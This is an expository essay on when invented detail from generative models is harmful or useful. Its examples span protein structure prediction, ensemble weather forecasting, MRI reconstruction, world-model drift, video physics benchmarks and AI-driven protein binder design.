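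Predictions from the same model can agree and still be wrong. Cereblon, a human protein that some cancer drugs bind to, has an open shape when nothing is attached to it and a closed shape when it holds a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples of the empty protein. The wrong structure does not look invented because it accurately shows cereblon in its drug-bound state. Repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 do not reproduce the range of shapes that a molecule takes in solution, so ten matching samples are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

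Confidence scores can fail too. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports such failures in AlphaFold and in ESMFold, another structure predictor, for sequences with deliberately chosen mutations. The predicted structures stayed the same when, physically, they should have changed. This particularly concerns protein designers, because they work with sequences unlike those found in nature.

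### Weather forecasts that disagree

In weather forecasting, unlike in AlphaFold 3, the variation between samples is supposed to carry information. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny difference in today's conditions can lead to very different weather two weeks later. Forecasters therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possibilities. Traditionally, they solve the equations of the atmosphere again for each forecast, which takes a lot of computing power.

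GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecasts the weather using diffusion. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that the model takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere, generates the next one by removing noise, and feeds the result back in to generate the one after. Thirty steps of 12 hours make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with different noise produces an ensemble of forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, compared these ensembles with those from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which then had the leading operational system, and GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

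Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. Half of the ensemble's forecasts might show the northern route and half the southern one. Half of them will be wrong, but they are not hallucinations, because each represents only something the weather might do. Averaging the two routes would put the storm straight over the city, where it is unlikely to go. A single smooth average can therefore be more misleading than a set of forecasts that contradict one another. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the version of the GenCast paper published in *Nature*, counts it as a strength that the model generates sharp individual forecasts rather than averages.

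The ensemble as a whole can still be wrong. If 30 of its 100 members show rain, the chance of rain seems to be 30%. Rathkopf, following the philosopher Wendy Parker, points out that this inference needs further evidence, since the members come from modelers' choices and are not a random sample of possible futures. The evidence comes from calibration, which means checking past forecasts against what happened. If it rained on about 30% of the occasions when 30 members showed rain, the disagreement among members is a reliable measure of uncertainty. But if it rained on 60% of those occasions, the ensemble misrepresents the weather, even if every member shows something that could have happened.

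Forecasters also need to reward variety only when it is warranted. One common measure, the continuous ranked probability score, does this by comparing the members with the outcome and with each other:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two members drawn at random, and E is the average over such draws. Lower scores are better. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 0 or 10 degrees, depending on whether a cold front arrives. An ensemble in which every member predicts 5 is 5 degrees off either way and has no variety, so it scores 5. An ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 10 is also off by 5 on average, but two random members differ by an average of 5, so it scores 2.5. If the front were certain to arrive, the same variety would be a fault, because the divided ensemble would still score 2.5 while one with every member at 0 would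 score a perfect 0.

This score, like most checks of calibration, is usually computed for a single place and time. Suppose two neighboring towns always have the same weather, and each has a 50% chance of rain. If an ensemble chooses the weather for each town separately, its forecast for either town will be perfectly calibrated, but half of its members will show rain in only one of the towns, which never happens in reality. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* therefore also tests GenCast on tasks that depend on combinations of values, such as the total output of wind farms in a region and the tracks of tropical cyclones. GenCast beat the European ensemble on these tasks as well as on forecasts for single places.

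A member that shows an impossible combination is a hallucination in Rathkopf's revised sense. His example is hydrostatic balance, the near-equality between the weight of the air and the pressure difference that holds it up. It links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature:

h = (RT / g) ln(p₁ / p₂)

Here h is the layer's thickness, T its average temperature in kelvins, R the gas constant for dry air, g the acceleration due to gravity, and p₁ and p₂ the pressures at the layer's bottom and top. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, a layer at 273 kelvins is about 5,540 meters thick, and one at 263 kelvins is about 5,330. A generated weather map could show the warmer temperature with the smaller thickness. Each number is ordinary alone, so a forecaster would need a special test to find the contradiction.

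Rathkopf's 2025 draft presented GenCast, like AlphaFold, as part of a workflow that uses theoretical constraints in training. But the papers on GenCast describe training it to match the joint distribution of the next state of the atmosphere, with no penalty for breaking physical laws. The physics comes from the training data, which are decades of reanalysis (past weather reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model). A network can learn hydrostatic balance from such data, but nothing forces every forecast to satisfy it.

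In the revision, Rathkopf replaces GenCast with SEEDS, a diffusion model that starts with a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512. Its developers acknowledged that they could not rule out hallucinations in individual generated forecasts. Rathkopf argues that these hallucinations do little harm if they are rare and do not all err in the same direction, because each generated forecast contributes only a small part of the overall forecast.

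His argument is convincing for ordinary weather but weaker for extremes. If five of the 512 members are physically impossible, they can change the forecast probability of rain by at most about one percentage point. But if only five sound members show a dangerous cyclone, five more with false cyclones would double its apparent probability. Estimating the risk of rare disasters is one of the main reasons to use such large ensembles, so forecasters have to check calibration for those events separately. They also need reason to think future conditions will resemble those in the test.

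GenCast's forecasts can also score well despite physical faults. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes how Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology compared a year of GenCast forecasts from 2021 with two conventional systems. They tracked the energy of the wind at the height of the jet stream, where small errors quickly grow into large ones. In GenCast, the differences between ensemble members grew realistically over large distances but not over smaller ones. Someone planning for the arrival of a large storm may never notice this fault, but a scientist using the ensemble to study how small disturbances spread through the atmosphere could reach a false conclusion.

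### Detail that a scanner never measured

Medical images look like photographs, but software has to calculate many of them from indirect measurements. Engineers write the problem as

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the true picture of the patient's body, y is the list of measurements, and A describes how the scanner turns x into y. The software has to work out x from y and A.

A very crude scanner might look at four pixels arranged in a square and measure only the total brightness of each row and column. One patient has bright spots, with a value of 1, at the top left and bottom right, and the other two pixels are 0, so every row and column adds up to 1. A second patient has bright spots at the top right and bottom left, which gives the same totals, so no software can tell from the measurements which patient is in the scanner.

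The difference between the two pictures is a pattern of +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row. All of its totals are 0. The patterns that A turns into zero make up the null space of A. If n is one of them, then A(x + n) = Ax, so adding n changes the picture without changing what the scanner should measure. Any picture splits into a measured part and a null-space part:

x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

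A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which recovers as much of the picture as the measurements determine, and I is the identity, which leaves a picture unchanged. For both patients the first term is a uniform gray of 0.5. The second term, to which the scanner contributes nothing, adds 0.5 to two of the pixels and subtracts 0.5 from the others, in opposite arrangements for the two patients.

Older software might set the missing value to zero, which leaves a gray square and hides both patients' spots. A generative model fills in the value based on its training data. If 95% of the patients in those data had spots at the top left and bottom right, the model will usually draw them there. Its picture will be right for most patients, but for the other 5% it will usually show spots in the wrong places.

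One check is to calculate what the scanner would have measured if the generated picture were true, and compare the result with y. This catches errors in the measured part. In the example, it would expose a picture with three bright spots, but the wrong pair would pass as easily as the right one. Noise makes the problem worse. If the scanner records a pattern at a hundredth of its real strength, scaling it back up also multiplies the noise by a hundred, so the software may have to guess the pattern even though the scanner measured it.

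Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can also produce invented detail when doctors want faster scans. An MRI scanner measures how strongly wave patterns, from broad to fine, are present in the body. Skipping three quarters of these measurements makes the scan about four times as fast. Scanners with several receiving coils recover some of the lost information because each coil picks up the body from a different position, but software has to supply the rest.

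The best-known early warning came from a related task, converting one type of brain MRI into another. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained models for this task and varied the share of training images that showed tumors. The model could remove a patient's tumor from the converted image when the training examples of the target type all came from healthy brains, and could add a tumor to the image of a healthy brain when those examples all contained tumors.

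These models produced images that, as a group, looked like the training examples, which is what their training rewarded. A tumor missing from an image might be more dangerous than an added one, since a suspicious spot usually leads to another test and a clear scan may not.

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, systems competed to reconstruct brain scans from the incomplete measurements produced by scanning four or eight times faster than normal. Radiologists reviewed the entries, some of which contained invented details. One system drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another added a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft in the brain. The organizers could identify these errors because they had the complete measurements, which a hospital using the faster scan does not have.

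Imaging software could use the forecasters' method and generate 100 pictures that all fit the measurements. If a lesion appears in 30 of them, and tests on fully measured scans have shown that such proportions are calibrated, the doctor knows the chance of a lesion is about 30%. Showing her only one of the pictures would hide that uncertainty. The proportions also have to be calibrated for patients like hers. A program tested mostly on healthy volunteers might greatly underestimate the probability for somebody with a rare disease.

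Premise 4 is therefore too broad, even for outputs that scientists use as evidence. Invented detail is harmful when it is presented as a fact about a particular patient or molecule without a warning that the data do not support it. Sets of invented alternatives can be good evidence if their proportions have proved accurate. Still, a surgeon cannot decide whether to operate from a probability of 30% alone. More samples from the same model cannot settle the question because the scanner did not record the part of the picture that would answer it, so the patient needs a fuller scan or another test.

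## Drift in generated video and simulated worlds

A world model can generate a game for someone to play, or predict what will happen when a robot pushes a box. If premises 3 and 4 were both right, the same invented detail would be harmless in the game and harmful in the prediction.

Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives an example of drift. In a generated video, a dog's collar disappears as the dog runs behind a love seat. When the camera pans back, the love seat has become a sofa. Someone watching for fun may not notice, but a robot using the video to plan a route around the furniture would allow for the wrong shape.

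### How small errors grow

Each step of a rollout starts from the world model's previous prediction, so errors in earlier steps affect later ones. The model gets little training on inputs that contain its own errors, because the starting state during training usually comes from a real recording.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's rollout of a simple maze with what really happened. The two agreed at first, but by the 17th step the model had put the agent in a part of the maze that the agent never visited. The picture still looked like an ordinary view of the maze, so the error could not be detected from the picture alone.

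A short calculation shows how far such errors can go. Let e be the largest error that the model makes in one step, and L the factor by which the environment can multiply an existing error in one step. After the first step the error is at most e. During the second step that error grows to at most Le, and the model adds a new one of at most e. After three steps the total is at most e + Le + L²e, and after H steps:

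error ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, every term in the sum is 1 and the bound is H × e. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this version for environments without chance events. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had derived a bound for environments with chance events, where the error is a distance between probability distributions. The table shows the bound for e = 0.01.

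| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

Whether early errors in a simulation fade, add up or multiply depends on the system being simulated. Friction brings a marble in a bowl to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so early errors fade. Two pucks sliding across ice at the same velocity stay the same distance apart, so an error in position stays the same size and later errors only add to it. In billiards, each collision magnifies a small difference in angle. Weather behaves more like billiards, which is one reason forecasters run many simulations instead of one.

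When L is above 1, a more accurate model helps less than one might expect. At L = 1.1, halving the error per step halves the bound at 50 steps, from 11.6 to 5.8, but the bound still reaches 11.6 by about the 57th step, only seven steps later than before.

The bound is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out. It can also be too optimistic in practice, because e has to cover every state the rollout visits. A model that makes errors of 0.01 on familiar scenes may make much larger ones once drift has led to unfamiliar scenes.

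The simplest way to limit drift is to keep predictions short, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many practical methods use short rollouts for this reason. A robot can predict the next two seconds, act for one second, then observe the real scene and start again, which removes the accumulated error. A program that generates a film or a fictional world can't correct its errors this way because it has no real scene to observe.

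### Predicting where a world model will fail

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination in world models comes mainly from gaps in the training data. To test this on a model whose training data they controlled completely, they built a collection of 210 simulated tasks, including arcade games, walking robots and robot arms. The collection contains 427 hours of video with a record of every action. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks.

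They found three types of failure. In the first, the encoder or decoder misrepresents the scene before the model has predicted anything. For example, the model could take a maze from outside its training data and put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. In the second, the model ignores the action, so it predicts much the same future whether the player presses left or right. The third is an impossible event during a rollout, like the Pong ball that jumps back into play.

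Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signs that require no labeled examples of errors. The first is how much a predicted code changes when the system turns it into a picture and back into a code. The second is instability in the last stages of noise removal, similar to the sign that Aithal and colleagues used to filter images. The third is how much the predictions differ when the system predicts the same step several times from different random noise.

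On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each warning sign had a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with rollout error. Part of this strong correlation may come from how Hansen and Wang measured it. They scored a rollout by how much it improved on a frozen copy of the last real frame, and they divided each warning sign by the amount of motion. When little is moving, the frozen copy is hard to beat and the warning signs become larger.

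Their own comparison supports this suspicion. The three signs distinguished rollouts that did worse than the frozen frame from the others with AUROC scores of 0.919 to 0.939, while the amount of motion alone scored 0.927. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signs were more clearly useful for detecting ignored actions, where they scored 0.868 to 0.887 and motion scored 0.803.

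Alrasheed and colleagues trained a separate network on real transitions only, to learn which states can follow which. Its AUROC was at most 0.80 in their two navigation environments. The network can also show where in the image the errors are, because they are concentrated. In long rollouts, the most suspicious fifth of the image patches accounted for over 80% of the error.

Because this detector ignores the player's actions, it is better suited to catching impossible events than possible ones that don't match what the player did. An agent that passes through a wall breaks the rules whatever the player pressed. But if the agent moves left when the player pressed right, the detector can't identify the error, because moving left is a possible move.

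If gaps in the data cause hallucination, filling them should reduce it. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of the frames in Hansen and Wang's training set, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. They gave the model extra training in which every task came up equally often, a method they call coverage-aware training. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on average, or about 18% less squared error per pixel, and all three warning signs fell. A model with the same amount of extra training, but with the balanced data used only for its encoder and decoder, improved by 0.42 decibels, so longer training does not explain the whole gain.

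The remaining ten tasks were new to the model. For each one, Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories, or recorded attempts, in several ways and trained the model further on them. A planning program then used the model to choose actions, looking 32 steps ahead and restarting from the real state every 16 steps. The table shows its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the 50 trajectories | Rollout accuracy compared with a frozen frame | Task score |
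|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Seeking out likely hallucinations | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert program | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

The fourth row shows the main success. The system used its own warning sign to look for situations it was likely to get wrong, and reached about 90% of the score from expert data without an expert. Choosing actions at random scored 0.118.

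The second and third rows matter more for the dispute about hallucination. Training on recordings in which nobody acted made the model's pictures far more accurate, but its task score fell from 0.276 to 0.163. The model had learned what the new worlds looked like but very little about what its actions would do there. Each task was attempted three times, so small differences in score may be due to luck, but the divergence between picture accuracy and task score is large.

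Hansen and Wang say that their results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots, whose sensors are noisy and capture only part of the scene. Their simulators also let them collect as much new data as they liked, whereas a real robot would break things if it sought out the situations where its model was least reliable.

### Worlds made for play

Drift was easy to see in Oasis, which the companies Decart and Etched released in October 2024. It imitated Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build with blocks, but a neural network generated every frame in response to the player's controls. A player who turned away from a hill and then back could find a different landscape. Players found these dreamlike changes entertaining for a while and shared videos of them.

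Google DeepMind announced a more stable system, Genie 3, in August 2025. The company said that the system's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reached back about a minute. In January 2026 the company opened the system to some subscribers as Project Genie and limited each generated world to 60 seconds. A minute of memory is enough for a player to walk around a house and find the front door where it was, but not to bury something and come back for it the next day.

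Newer systems such as Odyssey 3 Pro and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 have scores on physics tests, but those tests use five-second clips, which are too short to show whether a world will stay consistent for an hour.

A game world has no target, so a strange hill cannot be wrong about a real one, but it can still contradict what the player has already seen. Whether that matters depends on what the player is trying to do. Someone wandering through a landscape loses little if a mountain moves. In a racing game, a bend that moves between laps makes practice useless, and a puzzle becomes unsolvable if the key vanishes. Premise 3 therefore holds for the wanderer but fails for the racer and the puzzle solver.

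*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a usable simulator. Its rollouts must stay coherent over many steps, respond sensibly to changes in the action, and obey the laws of the world they represent. Most games need the first two as much as a robot does, but they differ on the third because a game's designer can choose the laws.

Developers can also have an ordinary program record the facts that players rely on, such as the map, the score and the player's inventory, and use the generative model only to draw them. The Scientific American article describes a related proposal called TeleWorld, in which a continuously updated model of the scene in space and time guides the video generator to keep objects such as the love seat from changing into something else.

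Some creative work breaks physical laws on purpose. A director may want rain that falls upward, but probably still wants the actors' feet to stay on the ground. *PhyWorldBench*, a test of video models, includes "Anti-Physics" prompts that ask for impossible events. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) reports a method that improved several video generators on both these prompts and the ordinary ones. A higher score on the impossible prompts means that the model followed the instructions better, not that it made more accidental errors. On this evidence, a video model can get better at fantasy without getting worse at physics.

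### Whether realistic video obeys physical laws

Developers often describe video generators as world simulators, reasoning that a model must learn how objects move to predict the next frame well. Others argue that a model can produce convincing motion by copying common patterns from its training videos.

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues used synthetic environments to study whether larger video models get better at classical mechanics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that a video model can learn specific physical laws from enough data. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues are less hopeful in *Physically Viable World Models* (2026). They conclude from research in controlled mechanics environments that a model's errors on unfamiliar cases can depend more on visual similarity than on the quantities that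 determine motion. For example, a model might make a fast red ball move slowly because the red balls in its training videos were slow.

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark by filming 66 experiments with real objects from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The benchmark gives a model the start of the video and compares the next five seconds it generates with the recording.

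Three of its four measures compare where movement happens, where and when it happens, and where and how much of it there is. The fourth compares the pixels directly. For the first measure, a program marks every part of the picture where something moves, then divides the area marked in both videos by the total area marked in either. If a real ball crosses 100 small squares and the generated ball also crosses 100, but only 60 are the same, the result is 60/140, or 0.43. Two real recordings of the same experiment do not match perfectly, and they scored 0.678 on average. Motamed and colleagues therefore filmed everything twice and set the final scale so that a second real recording scores 100.

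The best of eight models scored 29.5. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, came last with 10.0, even though its videos looked the most realistic. Another AI model, asked to pick the generated video from a pair, was right only 55.6% of the time with Sora's videos, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Runway Gen 3, another generator, had to continue a video of a burning match being lowered into water. Each frame it produced was sharp and realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

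Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the two could still be related. Sora's low score came partly from camera cuts, which the test penalizes heavily even though they break no physical law.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) also found that, of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. After correcting these problems and changing the scoring formula, they tested six models, which scored between 25.3 and 34.8. Clearer prompts alone raised the newer Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because they stopped unwanted camera movement. The same product had scored 40.6 with the old prompts in a single run in October 2025, six months earlier. Anyone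 who relies on a hosted video model therefore has to retest it from time to time.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported 45.5, the highest score among 17 models in a September comparison. In November, *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reported 55.0, ahead of FLUX 3 at 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro at 50.0.

K2V gives the video model less to invent. A language model first works out in words what should happen over the next five seconds. It then directs an image editor to produce a few keyframes, pictures of the scene at important moments, and checks each one before continuing. The video model only has to fill in the motion between them. This raised the score of the video model Wan2.2 from 32.2 to 55.0 without further training. A version of Wan2.2 with about a third as many parameters reached 50.0.

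The video model still often invented movement between two identical keyframes when they were far apart in time, although nothing was supposed to happen. O'Mahony and colleagues fixed this by inserting another copy of the keyframe every second. They also froze the picture once everything in the plan had come to rest, which probably helps on a benchmark filmed with fixed cameras. Some of the 22.8-point gain may therefore come from keeping the picture still rather than from better physics.

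A generated video can be physically sound and still differ from the recorded one, so a low score does not always mean that the model got something wrong. *PSC-Gen* (2026) gives the example of a lit candle, where the generated flame can flicker naturally without matching the recorded flame pixel for pixel. A score of 55 also does not mean that a model gets 55% of physics right.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) avoids this problem by measuring quantities such as position, speed and momentum in the generated video and checking them against physical laws. Chen and colleagues tested six models on 600 prompts. Seedance 2.5, the best overall, scored 92.2 out of 100 for following text instructions but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, and no other model scored higher on mechanics. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so the gap between those two scores depends partly on their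 choices. Comparisons between models on the same measure are more reliable.

Those comparisons show that buyers can learn little from the visual quality of a model's videos about whether it follows physical laws such as conservation of momentum. With text prompts, Wan2.2 scored 68.1 for visual quality, close to Seedance 2.5's 68.4, but only 20.5 for mechanics. MiniMax H3 had the lowest visual quality of the six models and the second-best mechanics. However, the best model for mechanics was also the best for visual quality, so the two may improve together as models become more capable.

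### What a robot needs from a simulation

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, separate errors of appearance, such as blurred textures, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. They call the first kind merely aesthetic, which is true of a blurred carpet but not of every visual error. Hansen and Wang's model drew the wrong maze walls before it had predicted any motion, and a planner relying on that image would send its agent into a wall.

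Thorpe and colleagues propose a test based on the decision someone has to make. They argue that a world model only needs to preserve whatever can change the answer to a particular question about an action. For a robot that pours a drink, this may include the shape of the glass and the thickness of the liquid, while the pattern on the tablecloth can be invented. To predict whether a wall will tip or slide when a robot pushes it, the model needs the height of the push and the friction of the floor.

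Their simulations show why realistic video is not enough. Some scenes look almost identical but have different physics. For example, a tower of wooden blocks and a similar one made of steel collapse differently when a ball hits them. Observation alone may not reveal the difference, just as the totals from the crude scanner could not distinguish two patients. Recordings of balls hitting towers would help the model only if they also gave it some way to tell which material each tower was made of.

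Hansen and Wang's claim that hallucination is a problem of data coverage applies only when the model's input contains enough information to predict what comes next. In their simulated tasks, the recent frames and the action usually do, so more examples help. But if the missing fact is the weight of a closed box, more videos of closed boxes will not supply it, and the robot has to lift the box or be told its weight.

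The proposal also has a weakness, because somebody has to know in advance which details matter. An engineer who models the thickness of the liquid may forget that the glass is wet and will slip. Thorpe and colleagues want a program to choose the relevant variables automatically, and they describe this as the central open problem. Until someone solves it, there is some value in a model that includes apparently irrelevant details, because some of them may turn out to matter.

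Supporters of learned simulators can reply that a robot does not need an accurate simulation if it trains in enough different ones. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how stiff a kitchen drawer is. She can train the robot on thousands of simulated drawers, some loose and some nearly stuck. A robot that has learned to open all of them, by pulling gently at first and then harder, will probably open the real one too. The invented drawers are useful because they are varied, in the same way that Rathkopf's 10,000 invented cats could train a cat detector.

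There is some evidence that generative models can help in this way. Chen and Zhu describe several systems in which robots learn partly from imagined rollouts and need less practice in the real world. NVIDIA's technical report on Cosmos 3 says that a version with additional training was then the top robot-control model in the RoboArena ranking. This shows that a model trained to generate and predict the world can be a good basis for controlling a robot, but not that its rollouts are accurate, since a robot might act well on what the network has learned without ever using a generated video.

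Training on varied simulations protects a robot only against errors that differ between them. If every simulated drawer opens when the robot's hand passes through the handle, training on more of them will reinforce the wrong movement. A robot can also learn to exploit rare errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation and warns that it can get worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model.

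Suppose a robot's planner uses a world model to compare 1,000 ways to carry a tray to the next room. The model predicts 999 of them correctly, but in the other it shows the tray passing through a door frame. That route is the shortest, so the planner chooses it and the robot hits the door frame. A viewer who watched one rollout at random would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Premise 4 needs the same kind of correction for robots as premise 3 does for games. A developer who trains a robot in invented kitchens and then tests it in a real one, at low speed and with nobody nearby, is using the simulation for exploration. A bad kitchen wastes some computing time. If she uses the same rollouts to certify that the robot is safe around children, she is treating them as evidence, and one invented gap in a door frame can make the certificate false. Varied training cannot justify that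 certificate, so she needs trials with real door frames, including the routes that the planner ranks highest.

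## Invention as the first step of discovery

Scientists depend on ideas that no evidence yet supports. This counts against Premise 5, which is that people should tolerate invented content in the arts and keep it out of the sciences. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

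In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is how scientists establish whether it is right. Using a generative model to explore ideas belongs to discovery, and using its output as evidence belongs to justification. A model whose suggestions are wrong 99 times out of 100 is worthless as a source of evidence, but it can still be useful for discovery if researchers can test those suggestions easily and accurately.

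Some philosophers, including Paul Feyerabend, rejected the distinction between discovering ideas and justifying them. One reason to doubt it is that no laboratory can test every idea, so whoever picks the ideas to test has already started to judge them. If a model proposes only certain kinds of ideas, even perfect testing won't recover the others.

### Proteins designed from random sequences

A protein designer looks for a chain of amino acids that will fold into a stable shape. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10^130 possible sequences, and nearly all of them would not settle into any shape. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues searched these sequences with trRosetta, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The name "hallucination" comes from programs such as Google's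 DeepDream, which alter a picture until a network trained to recognize faces detects one.

For every pair of amino acids in a chain, trRosetta gives probabilities for the distance between them and for their orientation. With a natural protein, most of the probability goes to a few distances. With a random sequence, the prediction is blurry. Anishchenko and colleagues measured sharpness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distances is

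D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the probability that trRosetta gives to distance i. The background probability q_i depends on the length of the chain and how far apart the two amino acids are along it, but not on their types. Suppose there are only four possible distances and the background gives each one 25%. A prediction of 25% for each has a D of 0, while a prediction of 97% for one distance and 1% for each of the others has a D of 1.22.

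The search started with 100 random amino acids. At each step, the program replaced one of them at random, ran trRosetta again and kept the change if the overall score rose. If the score fell by d, it kept the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that decreases during the search. For example, it would accept a fall of 0.02 about 37% of the time at T = 0.02, but only 2% of the time at T = 0.005. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search move past sequences that no single replacement would improve. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were almost always at least as sharp as those for natural proteins.

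A high score shows only that trRosetta is confident, and such a long search might have found sequences that trigger the network's mistakes. Anishchenko and colleagues therefore chose 129 varied designs and checked them with Rosetta, a physics-based folding program that the search had not used. For 82 of them, the best structure Rosetta found was close to the design. The researchers then ordered synthetic genes for all 129 and put them into *E. coli* bacteria to make the proteins.

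| Stage | Number of designs |
|---|---|
| Generated by computer | 2,000 |
| Tried in the laboratory | 129 |
| Formed single molecules or small clusters, with spectra that fit the design | 27 |
| Confirmed by a detailed structure | 3 |

The spectra were a fairly weak test, because they show roughly how much of a protein consists of spirals or sheets but not how those parts fit together. The three detailed structures are much better evidence. In two of them, the backbone atoms were typically about 2 ångströms from their predicted positions, roughly the width of an atom. In the third, each half matched its prediction well, but the angle between the halves differed slightly from the design. One of the proteins also paired with a copy of itself, although the designers had modeled it as a single molecule.

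All 2,000 designs were new, so none was wrong about an existing protein. But the prediction that a particular sequence would fold into a particular shape could be wrong. Of the designs tried, 27 (21%) succeeded, so anyone who had relied on the predictions without testing them would usually have been disappointed.

### Success rates since 2021

Much of the later work concerns binders, proteins that attach to another chosen protein and might, for example, block a virus. BindCraft designs them by working backward through AlphaFold 2. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports laboratory success rates from 10% to 100%. Princeton University lecture slides with the same title (2026) give an overall rate of 46%.

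Success depends heavily on which protein the binder must attach to. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes an outside test in which researchers used the program to design peptides, which are chains of amino acids shorter than most proteins. They found binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for a site on another protein, WDR5, but detected no binding with the peptides they designed for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that many cancer drugs act on.

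Some published success rates give the share of target proteins with at least one working design, rather than the share of designs that worked. *BoltzGen* reports strong binders for 66% of a set of unfamiliar proteins, with at most 15 designs tested for each. If each design had only a 7% chance of working, 15 attempts would produce at least one success about 66% of the time. *SeedProteo* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that 70% to 80% of designs worked, but for only two proteins.

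A larger test used AI agents to run the whole design process. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models a long prompt explaining how experts design binders. The models chose where each binder should attach, ran open-source design programs and delivered ranked lists of 30 designs. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the designs without knowing the models' rankings. Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs the models ranked first, 49% bound.

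Shanehsazzadeh works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he published the results for every design, including the failures. For one protein, 72 of 90 designs bound, and for another, none of the 90 did. For RBX1, a protein used in an open design competition, 28 of 90 bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. He did not determine the structure of any design, so the results don't show whether the binders attach in the way the models predicted.

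### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

William Broad's *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs* (The New York Times, 2024) presents the protein work as a leading example of useful hallucination. David Baker, who led that work, had just shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and told Broad that his laboratory had designed ten million new proteins. Broad also describes a catheter from Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech. A model proposed thousands of shapes, and the team chose one with sawtooth-like spikes that stop bacteria from swimming up the tube.

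Anishchenko and colleagues tried 129 protein designs, and only 27 passed their tests. Broad mistakenly wrote that microbes had produced 129 new kinds of protein.

His examples also mix different uses of a model. The catheter and the proteins were candidates for testing. Another example was a method of sharpening blurry medical images, described in a paper with "Hallucinated MRI" in its title. A doctor who reads such an image uses it as evidence about a patient, so the catheter's success is no reason to trust the image.

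Several scientists objected to the word "hallucination," telling The New York Times that the outputs were conjectures with some chance of coming true, whereas a hallucination is an illusion. The word also reminds people of psychedelic drugs. Anandkumar's paper on the catheter avoids it, and meteorologist Amy McGovern suggested "probability distributions" as a plainer description. The objection is sound for untested designs, which are not yet wrong about anything. But calling an invented spot on a patient's scan a conjecture would be misleading if the doctor doesn't know that the software invented it.

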